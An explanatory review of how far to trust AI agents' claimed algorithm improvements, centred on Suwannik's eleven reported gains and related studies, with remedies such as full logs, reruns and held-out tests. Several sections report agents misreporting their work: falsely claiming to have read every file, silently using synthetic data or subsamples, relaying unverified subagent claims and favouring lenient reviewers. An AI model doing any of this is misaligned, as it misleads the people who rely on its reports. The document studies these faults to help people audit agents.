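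Searching the files for the reported number usually doesn't reveal the fault, because the files contain so many numbers that such a search accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported claims. Someone has to check that the matching entry describes the same experiment. In Suwannik's study, the agent and Suwannik were at least once unsure which row of a published table held the baseline, and a search of the paper would have found the number from the wrong row too.

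The judge also found that the code differed from the paper's description in 52% of checks. One paper reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. The judge found obvious cheating, such as results typed directly into the code, in only 1% of the relevant checks.

GPT-6 Astra met the judge's integrity standards in 11 of 15 papers, while Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and four other agents never did. The pass rate also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model grade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, whereas the original judge had passed six of the same 30. Both judges ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight models) in the same order. The two annotators who traced the numbers belonged to the research team, but they worked without seeing the automatic checker's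 verdicts and agreed on 94% of the items they both labeled.

### Work claimed but not done

Luo and colleagues found one form of this fault while testing whether the systems would cheat by looking at test answers. They flipped 20 or 30% of the test labels at random, so a program could not legitimately score much above 80 or 70%, respectively. AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% in three of 20 runs and 97.5% in a fourth.

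In these runs the system often used a small sample of the data or made up its own sequences, though it did not look at the answers. Its papers sometimes failed to disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper, so readers would have believed that the scores came from the full benchmark. In its logs, it gave faster training or prototyping as the reason. Suwannik also caught Claude Code using synthetic data in place of the real datasets.

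*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) directly measured false claims about completed work. The researchers asked agents to review a collection of files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had chosen the scope of the review. The files all fitted within the models' context windows, so the agents could have read everything. The researchers compared each agent's final report with the record of what it had opened, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

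Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). The agent falsely claimed to have read everything in 53% of these incomplete reviews, did not mention the gap in 27%, and admitted it in 20%. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

False claims of a complete review could hide real problems. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 77%, but their readers knew that the review was unfinished.

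The rates come from five scenarios that Smyth and colleagues designed to demand thorough work, and applying them to research tasks would require further evidence. But an agent reporting on an algorithm may make similar claims, such as that it reproduced the baseline, compared the outputs on every test case, or tried the settings recommended in the paper. Someone has to check each claim against the commands the agent ran. In a small test of EviBound, a system for checking agents' claims against recorded evidence, an agent working without those checks claimed success on all eight of its tasks, and the evidence confirmed none of them.

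### How little the finished paper reveals

Luo and colleagues also tested how many of these faults an auditor could find by reading only the paper. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge 200 projects for each of four faults: easy benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics and selection by test score. Half of the projects in each set contained the fault. The systems rarely or never leaked data or misused metrics on their own, so the researchers planted some of those cases by hand.

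The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. When checking for selection by test score, it caught 32% of the faulty projects from the paper alone and wrongly accused 25% of the sound ones. With the logs and code, it caught 67% of the faulty projects and wrongly accused about as many sound ones as before.

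An auditor that is 74% accurate on a balanced sample can still be wrong in most of its accusations when faults are rare. Over all four faults, the auditor with full access caught 78% of the faulty projects and accused 30% of the sound ones. At those rates, if one paper in ten had a fault, only about 22% of the auditor's accusations would be correct. A stronger model or a human expert might do better with the same files, but no reader can count failed runs that the paper leaves out, which is the main argument for publishing logs.

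This difficulty also affects the evidence that selective reporting is rare. The judge in *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra, recorded selective reporting in only 5% of the relevant checks. It was a much newer model and had access to the agents' files. The 5% rate may be accurate, but it may also be too low, because to spot a missing run the judge must reconstruct the whole search, and the agent may not have saved every run.

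### Agents that gave up their best claims

Agents sometimes report results that make their work look weaker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference submissions, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents dropped their most marketable claims and reported negative results, although most respondents to the paper's survey expected them to cherry-pick.

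The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions, and the researchers behind the original submissions rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents were also selective about reviews. According to R&D World, they used several automated review tools, gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. Their self-review had never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds.

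*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes another encouraging case, a twelve-week experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories posted studies to a shared server and reviewed each other's work. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of the 62 agents announced something and then retracted or amended it before they published the study. They made 32 corrections, often within hours of the announcement, and nobody had required them to. But the corrections also show that many of the first announcements were wrong and would have misled anyone who read only those.

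Several differences could explain why these agents were more candid than those in InnovationEval, most obviously the goal they were given. Epoch asked for a method that scored better than a baseline, so an agent that didn't find one had failed. Kirgis and colleagues asked research questions, and "this doesn't work" can be a useful answer to those. An agent trying to complete its task has much less reason to hide a negative result when that result counts as completing it.

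The instructions differed too. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had been told to double-check the work of their subagents, the helper agents they gave parts of the project to. Smyth and colleagues' results suggest why this might help. Their experiment required agents to use subagents and combine the findings, but did not ask them to verify those findings. The agents opened more of the files when they had to delegate, but when a review was still incomplete, they hid the gap in 83 to 100% of reports, depending on the model. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

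Double-checking may explain how an agent learned that a favourable claim was wrong, but not why it then dropped the claim, since the agents in InnovationEval also knew their reruns were misleading. Repeated criticism from review tools, or from other agents in Maier's example, may have made exaggeration less attractive. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, and two case studies are too few to tell which mattered.

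Suwannik's instructions were closer to Epoch's. The agent had to beat a published figure and could finish early only by doing so. But the instructions also allowed for failure after 20 runs, and the plan files Suwannik required should make omissions easier to find.

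## The eleven reported improvements, one by one

The plan files are not public, so readers have to judge the eleven results from a table with one line per experiment and a few paragraphs of explanation. The table below gives each result, the main reason to doubt it, and the easiest check that would largely resolve that doubt.

| Experiment | Metric | Stated gain | Main threat | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
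| Image segmentation | Quality at high K | Global optimum, over 1000 times faster | Baseline: a faster exact method may already exist | Exhaustive search on small cases, then a race against a standard exact method |
| Combinatorial optimisation | Runtime | 193 times faster, consistently near-optimal | Correctness: the new program may do less | Time both programs to the same solution quality |
| Bioinformatics | Runtime | 10.5 times faster on typical inputs, 34.3 on large ones | Correctness | Compare both programs' outputs on the same files and computer |
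| Computational physics | Runtime | Reduced, no figure | Correctness | Run the library's own tests with the old and new function |
| Pattern mining | Runtime | 6.4 times faster | Baseline: not the paper's own method | Compare the lists of patterns found |
| Network security | Defence success rate | More than doubled | Baseline: a different simulator | Run the old defence in the new simulator on the same networks |
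| Graph machine learning | Accuracy | 8% | Baseline | Run both methods with several seeds and equal tuning |
| Distributed systems | Lookup latency | More than 2 times faster | Baseline: unequal computers | Time both programs alternately on one computer |
| Data streaming | F1 at 10 KB | Higher, no figure | Noise and scope | Repeat with new seeds at several memory sizes |
| Explainable AI | Sparsity | Lower, no figure | Scope: other metrics may be worse | Calculate the paper's other metrics from the same outputs |
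| Molecular simulation | Kinetic temperature error | Lower at all tested values | Scope | Test on a simple system with a known answer |

### Speedups that are probably real

For image segmentation, the agent reported a global optimum, the best score any solution could reach. Suwannik also describes an unnamed experiment in which the agent noticed that the score was a sum of separate contributions from each segment and proposed dynamic programming, an exact method. This is probably the segmentation experiment, because the agent reported a global optimum only for that problem.

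The details fit a common problem called multilevel thresholding. A greyscale image has 256 levels of brightness, and a program places thresholds to divide them into groups. There are about 2.7 × 10^17 ways to place ten thresholds, far too many to try them all. Many researchers therefore use metaheuristics, which are guided random searches that may miss the best placement.

Dynamic programming finds the optimum by solving smaller problems first. For every brightness level, the program finds the best way to divide the levels up to that point into two groups. To add a third group, it tries every position for the last threshold and adds the last group's score to the best two-group score for the levels before it. This works because the total score is the sum of the groups' scores, so the best division into three groups must contain the best two-group division of the levels before the last threshold.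 Finding ten thresholds this way takes only about 330,000 of these additions.

Anyone can check that argument on paper, and can check the agent's code by comparing its results with an exhaustive search for two or three thresholds, where there are only 32,385 and 2.7 million possible placements. A speedup of more than 1000 times over a metaheuristic is easy to believe.

The agent's use of dynamic programming may not be new, however. The agent wrote in its plan file that no earlier work in this literature had used dynamic programming for the problem, but Hegazy and Gabr (2026), in *A Dynamic Programming Framework for Discovering Count and Values*, trace its use in thresholding back to 1980. If the problem was ordinary thresholding, the agent rediscovered a standard method, and a comparison with existing exact programs might show no speedup. The optimum is also only the best value of one formula,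 and Hegazy and Gabr describe three common formulas that can favour different thresholds for the same image.

The 193-fold speedup in combinatorial optimisation is too large to be noise, but "near-optimal" leaves open whether the two programs do the same job. Suwannik doesn't say how close to optimal either program's solutions are, or whether the published method guarantees an optimum. The published program may also have been slow because of its settings.

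In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed how much one setting can matter. They gave four coding agents an established solver for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. They tested the agents' versions on larger maps the agents had not seen, with an hour per attempt. With its default settings, the original solver produced tours that were on average 2.24% longer than the best known. The agents' versions reduced this to between 0.014% and 0.073%.

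But when Lv and colleagues changed only the original solver's population size, from 300 candidate tours to 100, its tours were just 0.0143% longer than the best known, compared with 0.0144% for the best agent's version. All four agents had beaten this adjusted solver on the smaller maps used for development, but their advantage did not carry over to the larger ones. The gains did carry over in flow-shop scheduling, where jobs pass through a series of machines in the same order. On unseen problems, the agents' schedules were 0.45 to 1.08% longer than the benchmark values, compared with 2.05% for the original solver.

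These experiments measured solution quality in a fixed time, so they don't directly test the 193-fold speedup. They do suggest trying a few settings of the published program before crediting a new algorithm. Until someone does, we can conclude only that the new program is probably much faster, and that the factor of 193 may be partly due to a poor setting or a lower standard of solution.

In bioinformatics, the agent reported speedups of 10.5 times on typical inputs and 34.3 times on large ones, and attributed them to a redesigned algorithm. A faster computer would usually speed up all input sizes by a similar factor, so the larger speedup on large inputs suggests that the new algorithm's running time really does grow more slowly with input size. Someone would still need to check that the new program produces the same outputs as the old one and doesn't need far more memory. In one of Lv and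 colleagues' industrial problems, an agent's solver exceeded the memory threshold in 15 of 45 runs, although every solution it produced was valid.

Checking the outputs would probably add more than repeating the timings many times. *SWE-NFI* (2026) tested coding agents on improving software without changing what it does, with five repeats per agent. The average gains were generally stable among programs that passed the correctness checks, and most of the variation was in whether programs passed.

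The computational physics paper describes a software library whose main conversion function was slow. The agent found that the function solved a harder problem than necessary, and removed a slow intermediate calculation. This could plausibly explain a speedup, and someone who knows the library could probably confirm it by reading one function. Until then, the only evidence is the agent's own report. In that report, one standard test case got slightly worse, which presumably means slower, since all the tested outputs matched.

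Suwannik notes that papers about libraries may compare features rather than running times. The agent in this experiment may therefore have had no published time to beat, only the library's current speed.

### Comparisons that differ from the claim

Pattern mining means searching data for combinations that meet some condition, such as products that people often buy together. The agent's program was 6.4 times faster than a classical method. The agent used this baseline instead of the method the paper had proposed because the classical method did much better on the selected dataset, in both runtime and number of patterns.

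That makes the baseline stronger. For example, if the classical method was twice as fast as the proposed method, the new program would be about 13 times as fast as the proposed method. So the speedup may be real and even understated, but it doesn't show that the agent improved the paper's method.

The mismatch in pattern counts between the GitHub code and the paper is a more serious problem, because a program that finds fewer patterns can finish sooner. Someone could settle this by running the new and classical programs with the same settings and comparing the patterns they find. If the patterns are the same, only the timing conditions remain to be checked.

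The network security result compares two different simulations. The original team tested its defence on 200 networks with a proprietary simulator. Suwannik had no access to that simulator, so the new defence ran on 50 networks in a simplified Python substitute. The new defence's success rate was more than double the published one.

Suwannik gives no raw counts, and the uncertainty depends on the success rates, so the table shows two invented cases in which the rate slightly more than doubles. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which assume that the networks are independent random samples.

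| Old defence, 200 networks | New defence, 50 networks | Range for the old rate | Range for the new rate | Range for the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 successes (5%) | 6 successes (12%) | 3 to 9% | 6 to 24% | 0.9 to 6.3 times |
| 60 successes (30%) | 31 successes (62%) | 24 to 37% | 48 to 74% | 1.5 to 2.8 times |

If the rates were low, the result would be compatible with no improvement. If they were higher, the two scores would almost certainly differ, though one might be well short of double the other.

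Testing 200 networks in the substitute simulator would narrow these ranges but wouldn't make the comparison fair, because any defence would succeed more often in an easier simulator. Suwannik says the substitute was calibrated to approximate the paper's setup, but doesn't say which results it reproduced. Even a simulator that gives the old defence its published score can give a new defence the wrong score. Running the old defence in the substitute on the same 50 networks would show which defence is better there. Only the proprietary simulator could show whether the new defence beats the published result.

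### Gains that the published details can't settle

The 8% gain in graph machine learning could be relative or in percentage points. If the published accuracy was 70%, a relative gain would raise it to 75.6%, and a percentage-point gain would raise it to 78%. The agent needed 38 runs to get this result, so the gain may be due to luck.

But if the agent stopped at its first success, as instructed, the size of the margin is evidence against luck. Suppose the published accuracy is 70%, the test set has only 100 items, and the agent's 38 programs are equally good, each with an independent one-in-38 chance of beating the published figure. The first program to beat that figure would exceed it by 1.7 points on average, by at least 5.6 points about 3% of the time, and by at least 8 points about 0.4% of the time. Margins this large would be even less likely on a larger test set.

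The baseline is a bigger concern. Published accuracies for the same graph method can differ by more than ten points between papers. Suwannik also says the agent replaced the paper's method with an alternative rather than modifying it. The improvement may have come from choosing an existing method that suits this dataset better, or from tuning the replacement more than the original researchers tuned theirs. Running both methods on the same data split, with the same tuning budget and ten seeds each, would help distinguish these explanations.

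Other agents have also done poorly on graph problems. In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) gave agents 48 published machine learning projects and asked them to beat each paper's score. On the seven graph and molecular tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 succeeded in at most 18% of their six-hour runs. Over all tasks, the best combination of model and agent software succeeded in 49% of its 12-hour runs. Each run was a whole session, so it corresponds to one of Suwannik's experiments. These rates are a poor guide to what Suwannik's newer models should achieve, because the agents had a fixed metric and dataset and used 2025 models.

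In distributed systems, the agent reported that a new data structure made lookups more than twice as fast. A newer computer could explain a gain of that size, and the new structure may also use more memory. Timing both programs on the same computer and recording their memory use could quickly move this result to the "probably real" group.

A data streaming program summarises data without storing all of it, here presumably in 10 KB of memory. The agent attributed its higher F1 score to a more compact representation, which could easily raise the score. For instance, if each stored item takes 4 bytes instead of 8, 10 KB holds 2,500 items instead of 1,250. With 100 KB, both programs might have enough room and perform equally well. The published table omits the size of the gain and any results for other amounts of memory. The comparison is also fair only if every part of each program's summary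 counts towards the 10 KB.

For explainable AI, the only stated gain is lower sparsity. Some methods explain an automated decision by describing a change that would reverse it, such as a higher income on a loan application. If sparsity here means the number of details changed, lower is better. But an explanation that changes only the applicant's income can be useless if the new income is ten million pounds. Other metrics usually measure how large or realistic the changes are. Suwannik doesn't say whether this was one of the experiments in which another metric got worse.

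In molecular simulation, the agent reduced the error in the kinetic temperature, which a program calculates from the particles' motion. The error fell at every value tested, but Suwannik doesn't say how many values there were. If there were five, with independent noise, luck alone would produce improvements at all five once in 32 attempts.

The table lists a better estimate of momentum as the source of the gain. If the agent changed only this estimate, the program measures temperature more accurately, but the simulated particles move exactly as before and the simulation is no better. A particle on a spring could be used to test this, because its average kinetic energy and average spread of positions are known exactly. If the kinetic energy became more accurate but the spread did not, the agent would have improved only the measurement.

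### Errors that Suwannik caught

Suwannik doesn't say in which experiments the agent misidentified dataset files or used synthetic data. Readers can't tell which results come from corrected experiments, or which of the others anyone checked for the same mistakes. If reading the outputs reveals two in three such mistakes, and it revealed them in three experiments, one or two more affected experiments probably remain.

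A data mistake does less harm when both programs share it. In their flight-delay study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka told the agents that a column held scheduled departure times, when it held actual ones. Every program used the same column, so comparisons between runs were still fair, although the scores didn't measure how well the programs could predict a delay in advance. But if Suwannik's agent ran its new program on the wrong file and compared the score with a number printed in the paper, the comparison would be meaningless.

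Moukpe and colleagues used an automatic audit to look for faults such as typed-in scores and missing training. With one type of agent software, the audit flagged 33% of Claude Sonnet 4's six-hour runs and 48% of its 12-hour runs, and with the other type it flagged none. These rates can't be applied to Suwannik's results, because Suwannik used newer models and Moukpe and colleagues did not measure how often the audit flagged sound runs. The rates still show that faults can be common enough to matter in a set of eleven reported improvements.

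Besides catching mistakes and switching datasets, Suwannik redirected the agent in a few experiments when its target was unproductive. One experiment needed API keys (access codes for an online service), which the agent could not obtain. In at least two experiments, the agent pursued the wrong target because its instructions were unclear. One of these seems to be the pattern mining experiment, since the paper's own method had lost to another method in the same table.

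Suwannik and the agent therefore produced the eleven reported improvements together. Without Suwannik, the agent might still have reported eleven improvements out of eleven, because it did not notice that it had the wrong files or made-up data, but fewer of those reports would have been true. Suwannik doesn't count the interventions, so readers can't tell how many of the eleven the agent completed without help.

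### No independent reruns so far

Suwannik planned to check that the improvements were new, validate them fully, and then publish one paper per baseline. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no such papers, no public copy of the improved code, and no independent rerun. The blog post *Using Codex CLI to Improve Published Algorithms* repeats the results without any new runs. It gives only the larger of the two bioinformatics speedups and suggests that the thousandfold segmentation speedup came from coding shortcuts, although Suwannik's table attributes it to a new algorithm.

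Most of the checks in the first table would take minutes or hours of computing. An agent could do much of the work, although *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) warns that an agent's final message isn't enough evidence without records of what it ran. But an outsider can't start the checks, because Suwannik's paper doesn't name any of the eleven papers that its agent improved on.

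## Records, fresh tests and equal budgets as remedies

Naming the eleven papers would add only one column to Suwannik's table. Several other remedies are almost as easy, but each corrects only one kind of fault. For example, a complete log reveals failed attempts but doesn't make a noisy score more accurate, and a fresh test of the winner doesn't correct for a weak baseline.

### A log of every attempt

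Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, describes a simple way to record an agent's search. The agent works from four files. The first contains written instructions, including a limit on the number of experiments. The second is the script that the agent may edit, and the third is a scoring program that it may not change. The fourth is a log with one row per experiment, giving the score and whether the agent kept the change, discarded it or caused a crash.

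Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tried this on the problem of combining 23 professional forecasts of euro area economic growth into one that beats their simple average. Claude Code ran 661 experiments across three separate searches and kept 149 changes, so readers know that about 500 attempts failed.

The agent wrote the log, as it did in Suwannik's study, and could have left out a row. Shin guarded against this by saving every version of the script, so that the logged scores could be recomputed. But the public archive leaves out that history, so outsiders have to trust the rows for discarded versions. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, avoid the problem by having the harness, the program that runs the agent's experiments, keep the log. It records every proposal, including invalid ones and those whose runs failed.

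A log also shows how a search changed direction. Shin told the agent to tune one method and not to combine it with others, but also to try "more radical approaches" if it ran out of ideas. The second search ended with a different method, which ranks the forecasters, takes the median of the best ones and corrects for recent errors. That method may forecast better, but this doesn't show that the agent tuned the original one well. Someone who saw only the final score would probably miss the switch.

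Readers have no log of a search that nobody publishes. Suwannik could have closed that gap by posting the list of target papers before the first session, so that readers could count the papers missing from the results.

Google's system for writing scientific software shows why the total number of methods matters. The system uses a language model to rewrite programs and searches through thousands of versions. *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered empirical software* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2025) announced 40 new methods that beat the best human-made ones at merging single-cell datasets from different sources. The announcement doesn't include how many methods the system produced for this task, and 40 successes out of 50 would be much more impressive than 40 out of 500. Google did publish the search trees, so readers can also examine candidates that did worse.

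An auditor has to know what to look for, even in a complete log. The auditor in Luo and colleagues' study misjudged about a quarter of the projects even with the logs and code.

### Measuring the noise and rerunning the winner

Jain and Linares used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose settings for small neural networks that steer a simulated spacecraft. In one task, the spacecraft had to dock without entering a safety zone. The score combined the distance from the dock with a penalty for time spent in the zone, so lower was better.

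They trained the starting network with ten seeds to measure how much its score varied by chance. The score averaged 8.45, with a standard deviation of 1.55. To count as an improvement, a new network had to beat that average by at least two standard deviations when retrained with new seeds, and it had to meet the safety requirements every time.

The best single run in the search scored 0.33, but when Jain and Linares retrained that network with ten new seeds, it averaged 0.61. They instead reported a wider network, which averaged 0.38 and varied much less. The reruns changed which network was best and how good it appeared to be. Both networks were still far better than the starting one, so the conclusion that the agent had improved on it stayed the same.

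These checks took at least 30 training runs, compared with 23 experiments in the search itself. That many runs takes a lot of compute for large models, but if a program finishes in 30 seconds, ten repeats each of the old and new versions would take about ten minutes.

Reviewers asked Google for the same kind of evidence. *Nature* published the reviewers' reports alongside Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2026), *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. One referee asked how many times the team had repeated each experiment and how often the system had reached a record. Another wrote that the gains on the single-cell task were "minimal for most models better than the prior best" and modest for the top one.

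In reply to a third referee, Aygün and colleagues said that they had run experiments in triplicate and that scores varied by around 5% from run to run. The top single-cell method improved on the best published one by 14%, well above that variation. Gains of one or two per cent are less certain. But each repeat was a new search that could end with a different program, so part of the 5% may reflect real differences in quality between programs.

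The nanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small language model, requires entrants to submit enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that their average validation loss is 3.28 or lower. Entries that speed up the computation without changing the learning method are exempt. If the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.0015, a method that averages 3.277 would typically need about five runs to pass the test, and one that averages 3.279 would need about 16.

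The rule stops entrants from submitting one lucky run, but it applies to each entry separately. Someone who fully tested 100 methods that were all exactly at the limit would expect one to pass by luck. The runs used to choose a method should therefore not count towards its test.

### Data that the search never used

New seeds don't show how a program performs on new data. Shin collected figures for 2017 to 2025 only after the three searches had ended, then scored each final method on them once. The table shows the change in forecast error relative to the simple average, so negative numbers are improvements.

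| Search | Experiments | Changes kept | Data used in the search, 2000–2016 | Later data, 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 42 | −14.2% | −5.5% |
| 2 | 228 | 61 | −49.0% | −18.9% |
| 3 | 201 | 46 | −19.2% | +8.9% |

All three searches reported a gain, but the third method did worse than the simple average on the later data. It had scored better than the first method during the search, so ranking the two by search score would have put them in the wrong order.

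The later data cover only 36 quarters, so they can't settle the matter either. None of the improvements is statistically significant. When Shin rebuilt the whole dataset from current sources, the third method beat the simple average by 3.8% on the same later period.

A language model's training data may also include information about events in the test period, even if the test data were not in the model's folder. This is a risk with any public dataset, including those in Suwannik's study. Newly generated test cases avoid this risk. For example, someone can test a route planner on random maps generated after the agent has finished.

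Hu and Tang calculated how much more accurate a small held-out set makes the reported gain. In their searches with 16 selection items, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 15.5 points. Scoring the original and improved instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search used.

An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as many of the gains people want to measure. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes about four times as many items. A small held-out set can therefore correct the average over many reports, but each single report remains uncertain. The set also works only once, because if the agent sees the result and tries again, it is using the set for selection.

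Sometimes there is too little data to set aside a large test set. SIREN, a procedure that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, gets more out of a limited number of test items. It starts after the search has ended, with a fixed shortlist of candidates and a pool of items that the search didn't use:

1. Split the pool at random into two halves.
2. Score every candidate on the first half, and give better candidates more weight.
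3. Score the candidates on the second half, and take the average with those weights.
4. Repeat with new random splits, ten times in the main experiments, and average the results.

No item is used both to choose candidates and to measure them in the same split, but every item can be used to choose candidates in some splits and to measure them in others. SIREN also calculates a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the choice of candidates and their scores.

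Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven language models and two ways of searching for prompts. The highest score in the pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above their reference value. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of that value.

That comparison favours SIREN, because the reference value is the score of SIREN's own weighted mixture. The weights were also nearly equal, since at the setting used a candidate with 40% accuracy gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%. SIREN's figure is therefore close to the average for the whole shortlist, and the best candidate may be better than that. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences come from the reporting rules rather than from errors in estimation.

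Someone who plans to use a particular program needs that program's score. Suwannik's agent stopped at its first success, so it had one winner per paper, and testing that winner once on unused data is the simpler choice.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

A search could also guard against luck as it runs by requiring more evidence before it keeps a change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test based on betting. The test runs the current program and the changed one on the same items and uses only the items that exactly one of them gets right.

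The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on the changed program each time. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 when the changed program is right and by 0.5 when it is wrong. In symbols,

E ← E · (1 + λ(2w − 1))

where E is the stake, λ is the fraction bet (0.5 here), and w is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The search accepts the change if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough. With one loss, it takes ten wins.

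If the changed program is no better, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected stake never rises above 1. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. This holds however often someone looks at the results, so the search can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone keeps checking it and stops when the result looks good.

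ZayxShawn tried PACE on small language models that rewrite their own instructions. In one set of runs, the possible edits included a single large improvement and many useless changes. An ordinary search, which kept every edit that raised the score, accepted about three changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them did not help on fresh problems. PACE accepted only the real improvement. In another set with no large improvement to find, the ordinary search accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and PACE accepted fewer than one.

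The guarantee covers each change separately, so a search that tests many useless changes may still accept one by luck. Hu and Tang add that the guarantee no longer holds if the search picks the best of several candidates before the test or reuses the same items across rounds.

PACE can also reject real improvements. When ZayxShawn made the available improvement smaller, PACE gained 14 points on average and the ordinary search gained 18. This is partly because PACE always bets half the stake. Suppose a changed program wins 60% of the items on which the two programs differ. Six wins and four losses multiply the stake by 1.5⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 0.71, so the stake tends to shrink even though the program is better. A program has to win more than about 63% of these items before extra data reliably helps it. A smaller bet would detect smaller gains, but more slowly.

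Hu and Tang tested other strict rules over whole searches, but not PACE. With 16 selection items, a rule that chose a candidate on half the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below the ordinary search on average, and a threshold calibrated on earlier runs ended 2.1 points below. Neither difference is statistically significant, but neither rule showed any sign of a benefit. A standard significance test did much worse on the question-sorting task, losing 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

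These rules may stop a search from building on small real gains. For a case like Suwannik's, it seems better to let the agent search freely and then test the final program strictly. Jain and Linares take this approach.

### Correcting for the number of trials

If nobody can run a fresh test, a reader can still lower the reported result to allow for the number of attempts. Finance has a well-known method for this, because people can test thousands of trading strategies on past prices and present only the best. They usually measure success with the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those returns.

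In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014), Bailey and López de Prado compare the best strategy with the luckiest of N worthless ones. In the notation used earlier for the winner's curse,

luck threshold = d · κ_N

confidence = Φ((reported ratio − luck threshold) / standard error)

Here d is the standard deviation of the ratios across all the strategies tried, κ_N is the same factor as before, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The full formula also adjusts the standard error for returns that aren't normally distributed.

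A reported annual Sharpe ratio of 1.2 from five years of daily, normally distributed returns has a standard error of about 0.45. If the strategies differ only by luck, d is also about 0.45.

| Strategies tried | Luck threshold | Confidence that the result beats luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.6% |
| 20 | 0.84 | 79% |
| 100 | 1.12 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 29% |

The same calculation applies to an algorithm. When an agent reports its best run, a gain of 2.5 points with one point of noise gives 99% confidence if the agent made one run, but only 74% if it made twenty.

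The correction is useless if the number of trials is unknown. A Sharpe ratio of 1.2 can produce any figure in the last column, depending on how many trials are reported, and someone who tried 1,000 strategies but reports only one gets 99.6%. For ten of Suwannik's eleven experiments, readers can only assume that the agent used the permitted maximum of 20 runs, and it exceeded that limit in the remaining experiment.

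Chance affects the scores of different versions of one program in much the same way, so a correction that counts every version as a separate trial deducts too much from the winner's score, even when the number of trials is known. A correction is therefore a poor substitute for running the winner again, which doesn't require knowing how many versions were tried.

### The same effort for the old method

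None of these remedies helps with a weak baseline. Jain and Linares were careful about noise but still had this problem when they compared their agent with a random search over the same settings. In a second task, guiding a spacecraft to a target, the agent's network missed by 0.10 metres on average and the best of 60 random attempts missed by 0.64 metres. But the agent had trained its network for longer than the random search was allowed to. Jain and Linares say this explains part of the gap and treat the comparison as only suggestive.

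One of Google's referees asked for a different equal-budget comparison, in which random sampling, the simple method that Gideoni and colleagues tested, would get the same total computing and the same expert advice.

For a claim like Suwannik's, a fair comparison would have three parts:

- **The same machine.** Run the original code and the new program alternately on one computer, with the same data and the same accuracy requirement.
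- **The same budget.** Give the old method as many runs as the new one had. An agent can do this in a separate session, with instructions to improve the old program's settings but leave its algorithm alone.
- **A tuner with no stake in the result.** Ask the old method's developers for their best settings, or have someone tune both programs without knowing which one is new.

Both tuned programs then need a test on unused data, because the old method's best score will now be partly luck too. For programs as fast as Suwannik's, the main extra work is running another agent session.

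Giving two methods the same number of runs isn't perfectly fair, since a method with ten settings needs more tuning than one with two. An equal budget also doesn't show whether a third method would beat both. A referee raised that objection to Google's claim of state-of-the-art time-series forecasting, which relied on a leaderboard from May 2025. The team answered that a fixed date made the comparison stable, but the referee still objected to the claim after the revision.

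Undoing the agent's changes one at a time also helps. When Jain and Linares did this for the docking network, only more training examples and longer training proved essential, and a network with just those two changes still met the target. If an agent's new algorithm loses its lead when someone restores the old settings, the gain probably came from tuning.

### Checklists

A reader who has only the report can ask:

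- Can anyone check the result directly, as with a proof or a packing of circles? If so, the number of failed attempts doesn't matter.
- How many runs, metrics, datasets and papers did the agent try? If the report doesn't say, assume at least the maximum that the instructions allowed.
- How much does the score vary between repeats, and is the gain several times larger?
- Does the final score come from data that played no part in the search?
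- Who ran the baseline, on what computer, and how many settings did they try?
- What happened to the other metrics in the original paper?
- Does the report name the original paper and link to the new code?

A reader who also has the logs can go further:

- Count the runs, including crashes and restarted sessions, and compare the total with the report.
- Find out whether the harness or the agent wrote the log, and recompute a few of the discarded scores.
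- Trace each headline number to its run, and check that the method, dataset, metric and seed match.
- Look for changes to the metric, the dataset or the scoring program after the first results came in.
- Look for near-identical runs that differ only in their seed.
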